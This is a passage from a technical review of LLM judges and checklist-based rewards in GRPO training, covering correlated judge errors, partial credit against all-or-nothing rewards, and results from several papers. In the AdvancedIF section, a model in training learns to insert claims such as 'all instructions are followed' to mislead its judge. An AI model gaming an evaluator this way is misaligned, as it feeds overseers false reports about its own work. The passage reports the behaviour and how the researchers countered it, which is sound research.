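The three strongest models come from three companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The mixed panel counts as the most independent because frontier and open-weight models shared few errors with each other. It was still less accurate here than the three strongest models because it included weaker ones. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

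Hossain and colleagues stress that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Similarly, checklist items might look nearly independent on average when the errors are all in two closely related items.

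Judges' errors seem to overlap just as much on rubric verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch included Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, hoping that a judge built so differently would make different mistakes. They compared its 84 most confident mistakes on graded criteria with the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges. Those judges had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed among themselves on many of these items, so part of the overlap may come from debatable labels. Pooling the judges did not significantly beat the most accurate one, and the best panel in *PRIMEAPE* didn't beat the best single judge either. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, is a counterexample. Its 21 judge configurations counted as only 2.6 votes, but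 the panel outperformed every one of them.

A little algebra, which none of these papers carries out, shows why the results are so mixed. Recall that alpha is how much more often a judge says yes to a met item than to an unmet one. Averaging two judges also averages their alphas, so a weak judge dilutes the signal of a strong one. If both have verdicts of equal variance and their errors have correlation rho, the average separates met items from unmet ones more clearly than the better judge alone only when

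```
alpha of the weaker judge / alpha of the better one > √(2 × (1 + rho)) − 1
```

For the average of two judges to beat the better judge alone, the weaker one needs 41% of the better one's alpha if their errors are independent. It needs 77% if their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among the strongest models. Averaging equally good judges helps at any correlation below 1, though it may help very little. A panel of unequal judges that make similar errors can easily be worse than its best member.

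Most of this work concerns evaluation, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested panels as training rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics of Rubrics as Rewards, changing only the judge. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so the panels combined holistic scores rather than verdicts on individual items. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the models trained with each of the five single judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Training on the plain average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307. Training on those two judges separately gave 0.296 and 0.338, so the average was closer to the worse result.

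Liu and colleagues raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347 by leaving out the responses on which the two judges disagreed most, about 5% of the total. When a response's ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced its reward with the mean of the remaining group, which makes its advantage zero. Their best version reached 0.364. It paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, applied the same filter and gave more weight to the rating with the higher confidence.

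The disagreements were systematic. In additional two-judge runs, the filter removed a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those removed. In one example, a response named the right hormone, motilin, but not the digestive process that the rubric also required. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 out of 5 and the DeepSeek judge rated it 2.63. Averaging a lenient judge with a stricter one at best halves this kind of error. GRPO would have removed leniency that was the same for every response, but this leniency was concentrated in responses that broke or skipped a requirement.

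It is uncertain how much the filter helps. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini alone set the reward and used the second judge only to filter, the score rose from 33.9 to 34.2 on a 100-point scale. In a test on 1,000 prompts, removing 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273, which is hard to explain unless training runs vary considerably by chance. The confidence intervals for these scores come from resampling the prompts and don't cover that variation. When a judge from another model family regraded the responses, the best ensemble still ranked first, but the filtered average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored lower than DeepSeek alone, 32.2 to 33.2. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with known answers, the best ensemble's lead over single judges wasn't statistically significant.

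### One omission in a long checklist

Even with independent errors, a longer checklist makes a single missed item harder to detect, an effect that the bound of 1/(4K) does not capture. Adding items makes the average less noisy but also gives each item less weight. A response that misses one item has an expected average reward only alpha/K below that of a complete one, while the noise shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√K.

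The next figures are a calculation from the item-level rates that Dash and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-20B, a sensitivity of 0.873 and a specificity of 0.717, and not a result of theirs. Alpha is then 0.59. A verdict on a met item has a variance of 0.873 × 0.127 = 0.111, and one on an unmet item 0.717 × 0.283 = 0.203. Compare a complete response with one that misses a single item, and take as the noise the standard deviation of the difference between their two rewards:

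```
gap   = alpha / K
noise = √( K × 0.111 + (K − 1) × 0.111 + 0.203 ) / K
```

| | K = 3 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.197 | 0.074 |
| Noise | 0.290 | 0.171 |
| Gap divided by noise | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Complete response scores higher | 57% | 53% |
| Tie | 33% | 26% |
| Incomplete response scores higher | 10% | 20% |

Going from three items to eight cuts the noise by two fifths, but it cuts the score gap between the complete and incomplete responses by more than three fifths. In a single round of judging, the incomplete response therefore wins twice as often. The model can still learn to include the missing item, because random errors cancel over many comparisons, but distinguishing the responses as reliably takes about 2.5 times as many. If the errors within each response had a correlation of 0.2, the ratio of gap to noise at eight items would drop from 0.43 to 0.28.

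Large differences, by contrast, become easier to detect as the checklist grows. If one response meets every item and another meets half of them, the expected gap is alpha/2 at any list length, while the noise shrinks as items are added. The ratio of gap to noise therefore rises from 1.1 with four items to 1.6 with eight. A long checklist is useful for distinguishing strong responses from mediocre ones, but not for distinguishing a complete response from one with a single omission. Detecting large differences matters most early in training, when responses differ widely. Later, most responses may miss one item or none, and small differences then matter more.

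At that stage, GRPO's reward scaling adds to the problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, whatever caused the variation. If all eight responses to a prompt are complete, false rejections still make their rewards differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for a checklist of eight items. GRPO scales these differences up to the size of real ones, so the update is as large as usual but its direction is random.

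This dilution doesn't affect a single holistic verdict, whose expected gap is its own alpha however many requirements there are. At the rates measured for GPT-OSS-20B, the holistic verdict's ratio of gap to noise is only 0.20, so the checklist is still clearly better at eight items. For GPT-OSS-120B, the holistic ratio is 0.39, while the checklist's is 0.40 at eight items and falls below the holistic ratio at nine. This crossing point is rough because the holistic rates count disagreement about content as error, which makes the holistic verdict look worse than it is. But the failed responses behind those rates also include some that miss several requirements and should be easier to reject.

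### Items that are hard to judge

So far every item has had the same error rates, but in practice judges are better at some questions than others. In *PRIMEAPE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people more than any other judge, but its macro-F1 was 58.5 for judging which response was more relevant and 40.2 for judging which was more natural. Error rates on checklist items like "exactly three bullet points" and "written in a warm tone" are likely to differ at least as much.

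Let item k have its own specificity and its own alpha. The formula for one expected verdict, applied to each item and averaged, gives

```
expected reward = (1/K) × sum over items of [ (1 − specificity_k) + alpha_k × truth_k ]
```

Meeting item k therefore raises the expected reward by alpha_k/K. The items have equal weight, but the reward for meeting each one is proportional to alpha_k, which measures how well the judge can recognise it. If alpha is 0.9 for the bullet count and 0.3 for the tone, getting the count right raises the expected reward three times as much. When the two conflict, for example because a warm opening sentence makes a response more likely to break the format, training favours the format. This happens even without reward hacking or correlated errors, and more items or more training won't correct it, because the distortion is in the expected reward, not the noise.

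Explicit weights don't prevent it either, because an item's effective weight is its assigned weight times alpha. Rubrics as Rewards assigns 1.0 to an essential item, 0.7 to an important one and 0.3 to an optional one. If the essential item has an alpha of 0.3 and the other two have 0.9, their effective weights are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.27. The essential item then counts less than half as much as the important one and only slightly more than the optional one. This may be common, because the requirements that matter most to a reader, such as sound reasoning or good advice, are often ones that no simple test can settle. If an item's alpha is negative, training rewards the model for failing it.

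In principle, Cai and colleagues' correction restores the intended weights if it uses each item's own error rates. GRPO doesn't cancel the correction here, because it changes the items' weights relative to one another. However, the correction divides each verdict by its alpha, which multiplies that verdict's variance by 1/alpha², or about 11 for an alpha of 0.3. The error rates must also be estimated. Even with 50 met and 50 unmet examples of an item, all labelled correctly, the standard error of its alpha can be as high as 0.1, and an item written for a single prompt will rarely have that many examples. Pooling items of the same type, such as all questions about tone, would provide enough examples, but it requires assuming that the judge handles them all equally well.

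## When partial credit misleads more than averaging helps

Averaging over items makes a reward less noisy but changes what it measures. A perfect judge would still give 2/3 to the response about the Métro, which has three bullets about Paris but uses the forbidden word. Whether that score is a mistake depends on what the response is worth to the person who asked for it. Dash and colleagues assume an incomplete response is worth nothing, and work out when the average is still a better training reward than a holistic verdict.

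### The relaxation gap

Dash and colleagues call the difference between the two targets the relaxation gap:

```
relaxation gap = true share of items met − strict success (1 or 0)
```

The gap is the score a perfect judge would give a response minus the response's strict success. For the four responses to the Paris prompt, it is 0 for A, which meets every item, 2/3 for B and C, and 1/3 for D. A response that met nothing would also have a gap of 0, so the gap doesn't measure how bad a response is. It is largest for responses that fail a single item. On a checklist of K items, their gap is (K − 1)/K, which is 2/3 for three items and 7/8 for eight.

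The gap also depends on how the checklist divides requirements into items. Splitting "Is every bullet point about Paris?" into three items, one per bullet, would raise B's gap from 2/3 to 4/5 without any change to the response.

The IFEval benchmark has reported both quantities since it was introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 followed every instruction on 76.89% of the prompts, and followed 83.57% of the individual instructions. For PaLM 2 S, the figures were 43.07% and 55.76%. The differences, about 7 and 13 points, only approximate the average gap, because a prompt with more instructions counts for more in the second figure.

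### When the average is closer to strict success

In the simplest form of this training, each response moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes that response more probable, by an amount equal to its reward minus a baseline. Dash and colleagues define the ideal update as the one that uses strict success as the reward. They then measure the mean squared error of two other updates against it, one that uses a holistic verdict as the reward and one that uses the average. All three updates share the same direction and baseline, so the comparison depends only on which reward is closer to strict success.

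A holistic verdict is 0 or 1, so it is either right or off by 1, and its mean squared error equals its error rate. If its sensitivity is p and its specificity is q, that error is 1 − p on a complete response and 1 − q on an incomplete one.

The average can be wrong by a fraction. Its mean squared error is the square of its bias (how far its expected value lies from strict success) plus its variance. Let p' and q' be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on single items, and alpha' = p' + q' − 1. On a complete response the expected average is p', which gives an error of

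```
(1 − p')² + p'(1 − p')/K
```

This is never more than 1 − p', so the average is at least as close as the holistic verdict whenever p' is at least p, however long the checklist is.

On an incomplete response strict success is 0, so the whole expected reward is bias. That expected reward is 1 − q' + alpha' × gap, and the variance is at most 1/(4K) if the errors on different items are independent. The average is at least as close as the holistic verdict if

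```
(1 − q' + alpha' × gap)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q
```

The length of the checklist appears only in the second term. Adding items shrinks that term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so if the first term alone exceeds 1 − q, the average is further from strict success at every length. Dash and colleagues state this as a corollary. In practice, a longer checklist widens the gap between the average and strict success for a near-miss.

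### The condition with measured error rates

At the rates measured for GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.477, q = 0.662, p' = 0.873 and q' = 0.717), a checklist of three items gives the following errors, using the exact variance instead of the bound:

| Items met | Gap | Squared bias of the average | Variance of the average | Error of the average | Error of the holistic verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.523 |
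| 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0.457 | 0.047 | 0.505 | 0.338 |
| 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.230 | 0.057 | 0.287 | 0.338 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.148 | 0.338 |

The average is closer for a response that meets one item and further away for a response that meets two. The bound of 1/(4K), which is 0.083 here, leads to the same result in both cases (0.313 and 0.541). In the second case, the squared bias alone is larger than 0.338, so no number of items would help. Setting the variance to zero and solving for the gap gives the limit at any length:

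```
gap ≤ (√0.338 − 0.283) / 0.590 ≈ 0.51
```

With eight items, the condition allows an incomplete response to meet at most three. The guarantee therefore covers complete responses and poor ones but not near-misses, which are probably the most common failures once a model is fairly good at the task.

A better judge of single items wouldn't bring near-misses back within the guarantee. The expected reward of an incomplete response is p' × (share met) + (1 − q') × (share unmet), and for a near-miss most of it comes from the first term, which is credit for items the response does meet. A perfect item judge would give exactly 2/3 for two items out of three, and the square of that, 0.444, is still more than 0.338. A better holistic judge narrows the guarantee. At the rates measured for GPT-OSS-120B, the limit on the gap falls from 0.51 to 0.44.

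The theorem applies to one response at a time, so the average can have a larger error than the holistic verdict on near-misses and still have a smaller error overall. Over the four Paris responses, the mean error is 0.34 for the average and 0.38 for the holistic verdict. But response A accounts for this difference, and the holistic error on A is probably overstated because the exact checks ignore content.

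### What "81.5% of samples" seems to count

Dash and colleagues also checked how often responses satisfy a stricter condition that compares only the biases and ignores the variance. A complete response satisfies it if p' is at least p, and an incomplete one if alpha' × gap is at most q' − q. They report that 81.5% of the sampled responses satisfy the condition, for both judges.

The limit on the gap is 0.055/0.590, or about 0.09, for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.003/0.572, or about 0.005, for GPT-OSS-120B. The training prompts come from a set that *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes as having one to ten instructions per prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which used the same set for training, gives the same range. With at most ten instructions, the smallest gap above zero is 1/10, which exceeds both limits. If the sampled responses were to IFEval's own prompts, which Zhou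 and colleagues built with one to three instructions each, the smallest gap would be 1/3.

Therefore, only responses with a gap of exactly zero can satisfy the condition, and those are the ones that meet every item or none. This is an inference from the published figures, and Dash and colleagues don't state it. It would explain why two judges whose limits differ by a factor of almost 18 have the same percentage to one decimal place. On this reading, partial credit makes no difference to the target for 81.5% of responses, and the other 18.5% are the partly complete ones, which all fail the condition. The 81.5% figure then can't show that the bias from partial credit is usually small. Some of the partly complete responses may still satisfy the theorem itself, as the response that meets one item out of three does.

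### How much depends on the premises

Whether the errors are independent matters little here. For the response that meets one item of three, the average does better until the correlation between errors on different items reaches about 0.45.

The assumption that error rates are constant matters more. The holistic specificity of 0.662 is a mean over all incomplete responses, and a judge presumably overlooks one stray word more often than it overlooks three failures. If the holistic judge passed more than about half of near-misses, meaning responses that fail only one item, the checklist average would be closer to strict success than the holistic judgment, even on a response that meets two items of three. With eight items, the holistic judge would have to pass about 65% of near-misses for the two to be equally close. Nobody seems to have published the pass rate for near-misses alone, so we don't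 know whether the average is worse for them at all.

The comparison between averaging and a holistic verdict depends most on the choice of ideal reward. Dash and colleagues chose strict success because their evaluation is pass/fail. That suits a file that a program must be able to read, where one broken rule makes the output useless. It suits a list of travel tips less well, and a medical explanation that covers seven of eight relevant points usually has most of its value. If the ideal is instead the share of items met, the comparison reverses. For the response that meets two of three items, the average then has an error of 0.05 and the holistic verdict has an error of 0.33, because the partial credit that the theorem counts as bias is now the correct reward.

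### What GRPO cancels and what it leaves

The theorem also uses the same fixed baseline for all three updates, so a constant error in a reward counts against that reward, even though GRPO would remove the error by subtracting the group mean.

The part that survives the subtraction is easy to write down. Share met is strict success plus the gap, so the expected average reward minus the group's mean is

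```
alpha' × [ (strict success − its group mean) + (gap − its group mean) ]
```

The first bracket is the push that strict success would give. The second is the distortion from partial credit, and it depends only on how a response's gap compares with the others in its group. With a perfect judge, and before GRPO divides by the spread, the four Paris responses receive:

| Response | Push from strict success | Push from the gap | Total |
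|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | +0.75 | −0.42 | +0.33 |
| B (uses "travel") | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| C (wrong number of bullets) | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| D (fails both) | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

Partial credit exactly offsets the push that would have discouraged B and C. If all the responses in a group had the same gap, there would be no distortion.

A holistic verdict with constant error rates has no such second term. After the subtraction, its expected value is alpha × (strict success − its group mean), which is smaller than it should be but has the right sign. The theorem is too favourable to the average because 0.224 of the holistic verdict's error of 0.338 on incomplete responses is variance, which training largely averages out over thousands of responses. The average beats the holistic verdict on the response with one item of three only because of that variance. The average's squared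 bias there is 0.230, compared with 0.114 for the holistic verdict. However, real holistic judges don't have constant error rates, and Cai and colleagues point out that errors which depend on the response leave a bias that a correction based on overall rates cannot remove.

The holistic verdict has an undistorted target but gives a weaker signal. *Rate or Fate?* gives the expected advantage of a right answer over a wrong one, under right-or-wrong verdicts, as alpha divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the responses to a prompt are complete and half miss one item of eight, a perfect verdict would separate the two kinds by 2. At the rates measured for GPT-OSS-20B, the holistic verdict separates them by 0.28, while the same calculation for the average gives 0.58. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are 0.53 and 0.55. So with the smaller judge, the average distinguishes complete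 responses from near-misses about twice as strongly as the holistic verdict does, even though the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover near-misses.

The error that matters in GRPO therefore differs from the error in the theorem. A near-miss that earns 0.7 does harm when it outscores attempts that were closer to a complete solution, or when its group contains no complete response. If the group has complete responses that earn more, the near-miss does no harm.

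### Two targets under a perfect judge

The average and strict success, used as rewards, are both at their maximum when every response meets every item. But a model in training is always imperfect, and the two rewards can rank imperfect models differently.

Suppose a prompt asks for a twelve-line poem about Paris that avoids the word "travel" and the letter "o", and the checklist has one item for each of the four requirements. A model could ignore the rule about the letter and write a good poem that meets the other three requirements every time. Or it could attempt all four. Suppose this works 40% of the time, and otherwise the poem has the wrong number of lines, isn't about Paris, and contains an "o", so it meets only the item about "travel".

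| Approach | Average reward | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the letter rule | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attempt everything | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.40 |

The first approach never succeeds, but it has a higher average reward than the second, 0.75 compared with 0.55. A model's expected average reward is its rate of strict success plus its mean gap. The first approach gets all of its reward from the gap, while the second gets 0.40 from complete poems and 0.15 from the gap.

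If a model uses each approach half the time, the mean reward is 0.65. Before scaling, a poem that ignores the rule has an advantage of +0.10, a successful attempt +0.35 and a failed attempt −0.40. Attempts average −0.10, so training makes them less common. If the reward were strict success, attempts would average +0.20 and poems that ignore the rule −0.20.

This can still end well, because complete poems have the highest advantage, so the model also learns what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. If it learns this fast enough, attempting everything eventually scores higher on average than the cautious approach. In this example, that happens once more than two thirds of attempts succeed. On an eight-item checklist where the cautious approach misses one item and a failed attempt meets two, more than five sixths would have to succeed. Until then, each update makes attempts less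 frequent, so the model has fewer to learn from.

Close to the maximum, the conflict disappears. Every incomplete response misses at least one item, so

```
rate of strict success ≥ 1 − K × (1 − average reward)
```

If a checklist has three items and the average score is 0.95, at least 85% of responses must pass every item. With eight items, the same average guarantees only 60%, and an average of 0.875 is possible even if every response misses one item.

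### Training with the average and with a holistic verdict

Dash and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Cohere's Command R7B, which initially scored 73.89 on IFEval, for 500 updates with each. One reward used checklists written by DeepSeek R1, and the other used a single holistic verdict per response.

| Judge | IFEval, checklist average | IFEval, holistic verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 80.80 |
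| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 85.58 |

Training with the exact checker reached 88.92. The pattern fits both the prediction that a checklist helps most when holistic verdicts are noisy and the separations of 0.58 against 0.28 and 0.55 against 0.53. But it consists of only two comparisons, and each score comes from the best run over several learning rates. If IFEval is scored by the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction, a result near 85% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The second comparison is then a tie, and the 3.4-point lead in the first is probably real.

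Training on GPT-OSS-120B's holistic verdicts raised the score by 11.7 points, even though the model rejected 45% of the responses that passed every exact check. Dash and colleagues attribute this partly to verdicts that disagreed with the exact checks but were sensible judgments of content.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since going from a holistic verdict to the average both splits the judgment into items and introduces partial credit. Separating the two effects would take a third run with an all-or-nothing reward computed from the same item verdicts, which Dash and colleagues don't report. The 3.4 points could come from judging single items more accurately, and partial credit may have added nothing or even lowered the score.

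With GPT-OSS-120B, the model trained on checklists scored 90.20 on MATH-500 and the one trained on holistic verdicts scored 88.00, a difference of 11 problems out of 500. This training included no mathematics for either model. Dash and colleagues offer partial credit as one possible explanation for the difference, but their runs don't test it.

### The quality of the checklist

The theorem takes the checklist as given. Strict success means meeting every item on the list, so a response can achieve it and still fail the user if the list omits a requirement. The item-level error rates also describe a best case, because they come from the true constraints rather than DeepSeek R1's checklists.

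Dash and colleagues tested the effect of the checklist separately, with scores taken after 200 updates:

| Who wrote the checklist | IFEval, judge GPT-OSS-20B | IFEval, judge GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained starting model | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| True constraints from the data | 85.90 | 86.58 |

With GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek checklists, the score is 4.8 points below the 87.20 reached with the exact checker. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints recovers 3.5 of those points, and the judge's errors account for the other 1.3. Errors in the checklist therefore lower the score more than errors in the verdicts, at least when the checklist is replaced before the judge.

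The larger judge adds only 0.7 points when the checklist consists of the true constraints, which fits the two judges' nearly equal accuracy on those items. It adds 5.9 points with the starting model's own checklists, probably because a stronger judge handles vague or combined questions better when it receives the original instruction as well as the item. These are also single runs, but a difference of almost six points is unlikely to be due to chance.

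The damage from a flawed checklist can vary greatly with the type of flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which negating the rubrics' meaning lowered the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics lowered it gradually. They also stress that a better judge can't repair a badly specified rubric, since it would still apply the wrong items as written.

### One model and one kind of task

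The training runs show that a model can learn from partial credit and become better at following every instruction. This is useful to know because the theorem doesn't guarantee it for the responses that matter most late in training. But all the runs start from the same model, and their prompts use the same 25 types of constraint as the benchmark, so they don't show how often this would happen with other models or types of constraint.

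Averaging also suits IFEval because conflicts like the one in the poem should be uncommon there. Randomly combined instructions can contradict each other (five paragraphs in under 20 words, for example), so Zhou and colleagues removed illogical prompts when they built the benchmark. Most of the remaining constraints concern separate features of the text, such as its length, case or closing phrase, and a model can usually satisfy one without violating another.

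The starting model already followed the instructions on roughly three quarters of the benchmark. If it does about as well on the training prompts, most groups of eight responses contain at least one complete response, which earns more than the incomplete ones. On harder tasks, a group may contain no complete response, and all differences in the average reward then come from partial credit.

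## What all-or-nothing rewards protect and what they cost

An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the judge's verdicts instead of averaging them, so a single no makes the reward 0. With a perfect judge, the expected reward equals the model's strict success rate, the share of responses that satisfy every checklist item, so a model can't raise its score by satisfying the full checklist less often.

In the example of the twelve-line poem, averaging favoured ignoring the rule about the letter "o". Under all-or-nothing scoring, that approach gets no reward, and adding ten more easy items to the checklist wouldn't help, because the poem would still fail one item.

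With all-or-nothing rewards, it also doesn't matter how a checklist divides up the task, at least if the judge is perfect. Splitting one item into three can change a response's average reward but not its all-or-nothing reward. Weights are unnecessary because failing any item reduces the reward to zero. This suits any task in which one failure spoils the result, such as planning a menu for a guest with a nut allergy. If a menu contained almonds but met the other seven of eight requirements, averaging would give it seven eighths of the full reward, even though it would be unsafe for the guest.

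### Meta's comparison of three rewards

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the all-or-nothing rule in RIFL, a training method from Meta. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick on human-written prompts, with checklists from a model they had fine-tuned to write them. A second fine-tuned copy of Maverick was the judge.

Early in the project, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. So He and colleagues added two items to every checklist, one against such claims and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a response that fails either item gets no reward, whereas with an average over ten items, failing one would reduce the reward by a tenth.

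They then trained with three rewards: all-or-nothing, the share of items met, and the average of the two. They tested on their own benchmark of 1,645 prompts, averaging six to ten items per prompt depending on the category. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the responses, and the score is the percentage of responses that met every item.

| Reward in training | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
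|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward beats the share of items met by 4.5 points, a gap that the choice of test prompts wouldn't easily explain. But two rows of the table may contain errors. The hybrid's average is listed as 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. Its score in the first column is also 55.7, so that number may have been copied by mistake. If so, the hybrid came last instead of second. The share of items met has by far the best score on instructions from earlier turns, but its score on complex instructions is almost 11 points below the starting model's. Every other model and reward in the paper scores higher on complex instructions than on earlier turns, so those two figures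 may have been swapped. Swapping them back wouldn't change the average.

He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The strict reward encourages the model to meet all the criteria, as the benchmark requires, and the share of items met may be noisier because the judge errs on single criteria. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker because the strict reward is calculated from the same verdicts, errors included. He and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and its conditions also favoured the strict reward. The starting model already met every item on about half of the benchmark prompts. If the training prompts were about as hard, most groups contained complete responses that could earn the strict reward.

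### Groups without a complete response

On harder prompts this is no longer true. If a response meets each of K items with probability r, independently of the others, it is complete with probability r^K, and a group of eight contains no complete response with probability

```
(1 − r^K)^8
```

A perfect judge then gives all eight a reward of 0, and the group teaches the model nothing.

| Chance of meeting each item | K = 3 | K = 8 | K = 20 |
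|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01% | 1% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 23% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 62% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 97% | nearly 100% |

With an all-or-nothing reward and eight-item checklists, a model that meets 70% of items would learn nothing from 62% of its groups of eight responses. With the average reward and the same assumptions, the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same score is less than one in ten thousand.

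Real items aren't independent, because a careful response tends to meet many of them at once. This makes complete responses more common than r^K. Differences between prompts, however, leave more groups without a complete response. If the chance of meeting an item is 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.65 on the other half, the mean is still 0.8, but 39% of groups with eight items lack a complete response, instead of 23%. Nearly all of these groups come from the hard prompts, where the model has the most left to learn.

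*Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains a coding agent on tasks selected for it, gives an idea of how much all-or-nothing rewards can hurt training. Selecting tasks for hardness lowered the agent's score by 3.00 points, the largest drop among the selection rules compared. The paper attributes this to near-impossible tasks, on which every attempt failed, leaving no useful gradient.

Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of eight reduces the chance that they all fail from the 62% in the table to 2%, but generating and judging them takes eight times as much compute. When exactly one of eight responses succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The strict reward often provides no training signal on hard prompts, but with a reliable judge it never reinforces an incomplete response.

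### Errors that multiply

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a complete response earns the reward only if the judge recognises every item. Dash and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.873 for GPT-OSS-20B. If errors are independent, a judge with that sensitivity recognises every item in a complete response 67% of the time for three items, 34% for eight and 7% for twenty. With eight items, two thirds of complete responses therefore get the same reward as worthless ones.

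False passes become rarer too. A response that misses one item earns 1 only if the judge wrongly passes that item and also recognises all the others. At a specificity of 0.717, the chance is 22% with three items and 11% with eight. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives the expected gap between a complete response and a near-miss:

```
all-or-nothing:  alpha × sensitivity^(K − 1)
average:         alpha / K
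```

The all-or-nothing gap is larger (0.45 against 0.20 for three items, 0.23 against 0.07 for eight), but so is the noise, since this reward can only be 0 or 1. What matters is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards. The following values are calculated from the same two rates:

| Responses compared | Items | All-or-nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
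| Complete and one item missed | 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Complete and one item missed | 8 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Complete and half the items missed | 8 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| One item missed and half the items missed | 8 | 0.33 | 1.18 |

For near-misses, averaging and multiplying are about equally noisy, because averaging dilutes a single omission in a long checklist and multiplying rejects some complete responses. Averaging is much better at separating responses that are far apart in quality, especially when neither is complete.

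The all-or-nothing reward produces more ties than the average, but when it does rank one response above the other, it is more likely to be correct. In one round of judging with eight items, it puts the complete response ahead of the near-miss 30% of the time, behind it 7% of the time, and ties them otherwise. The average puts the complete response ahead 53% of the time and behind 20% of the time.

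In Dash and colleagues' runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist's lead over the holistic verdict could have come from judging items one at a time or from giving partial credit. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are complete and half miss one of eight items. After GRPO's scaling, an all-or-nothing reward computed from the item verdicts would separate the two kinds by 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the average of those verdicts and 0.28 for the holistic verdict. So for near-misses, almost all of the checklist's advantage should come from judging items one at a time rather than from partial credit.

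Correlated errors and repeated votes can both offset some of the effect of multiplication. If the judge's errors cluster in the same responses, more of the other complete responses are judged without error, so the pass rate rises above 34%, even though correlation harms an average. If errors were random from one vote to the next, taking a majority of three would raise sensitivity to 0.956, and a complete eight-item response would pass 70% of the time. Judges repeat many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

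A faulty checklist item does far more harm under an all-or-nothing reward than under an average. Suppose the checklist contains an item that nobody asked for, and the judge marks it unmet in every response. Under an average, the item lowers every reward by the same amount, and GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every response gets 0, so the prompt provides no training signal.

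### A smaller reward for incomplete responses

The two rules are the ends of a scale. In the version of their method in which the model judges its own responses, Dash and colleagues write the reward as

```
reward = 1                   if every item is judged met
reward = beta × share met    otherwise
```

A beta of 0 gives the all-or-nothing reward and a beta of 1 gives the plain average. Meta's hybrid is the same formula with a beta of 0.5.

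With a perfect judge, the expected reward is the strict success rate plus beta times the mean relaxation gap. Beta therefore sets how much a model can gain by giving up on a requirement. In the poem example, ignoring the letter rule earns 0.75 × beta and attempting every requirement earns 0.40 + 0.15 × beta, so attempting every requirement is better whenever beta is below 2/3.

GRPO complicates this, because it rescales the rewards within each group. Here are the advantages of the four responses to the Paris prompt, first in their original group and then with the complete response A replaced by a second copy of D:

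| | beta = 0 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 of 3 items) | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.69 | +1.41 |
| B and C (2 of 3) | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.39 | 0 |
| D (1 of 3) | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.91 | −1.41 |
| *Without A:* B and C | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| *Without A:* both copies of D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When a group includes a complete response, a small beta discourages near-misses almost as firmly as the strict rule does. When no response in the group is complete, every reward is a multiple of beta, so dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels it, and a beta of 0.1 has the same effect as full partial credit. A small beta therefore gives no protection in these groups, where partial credit has the most influence.

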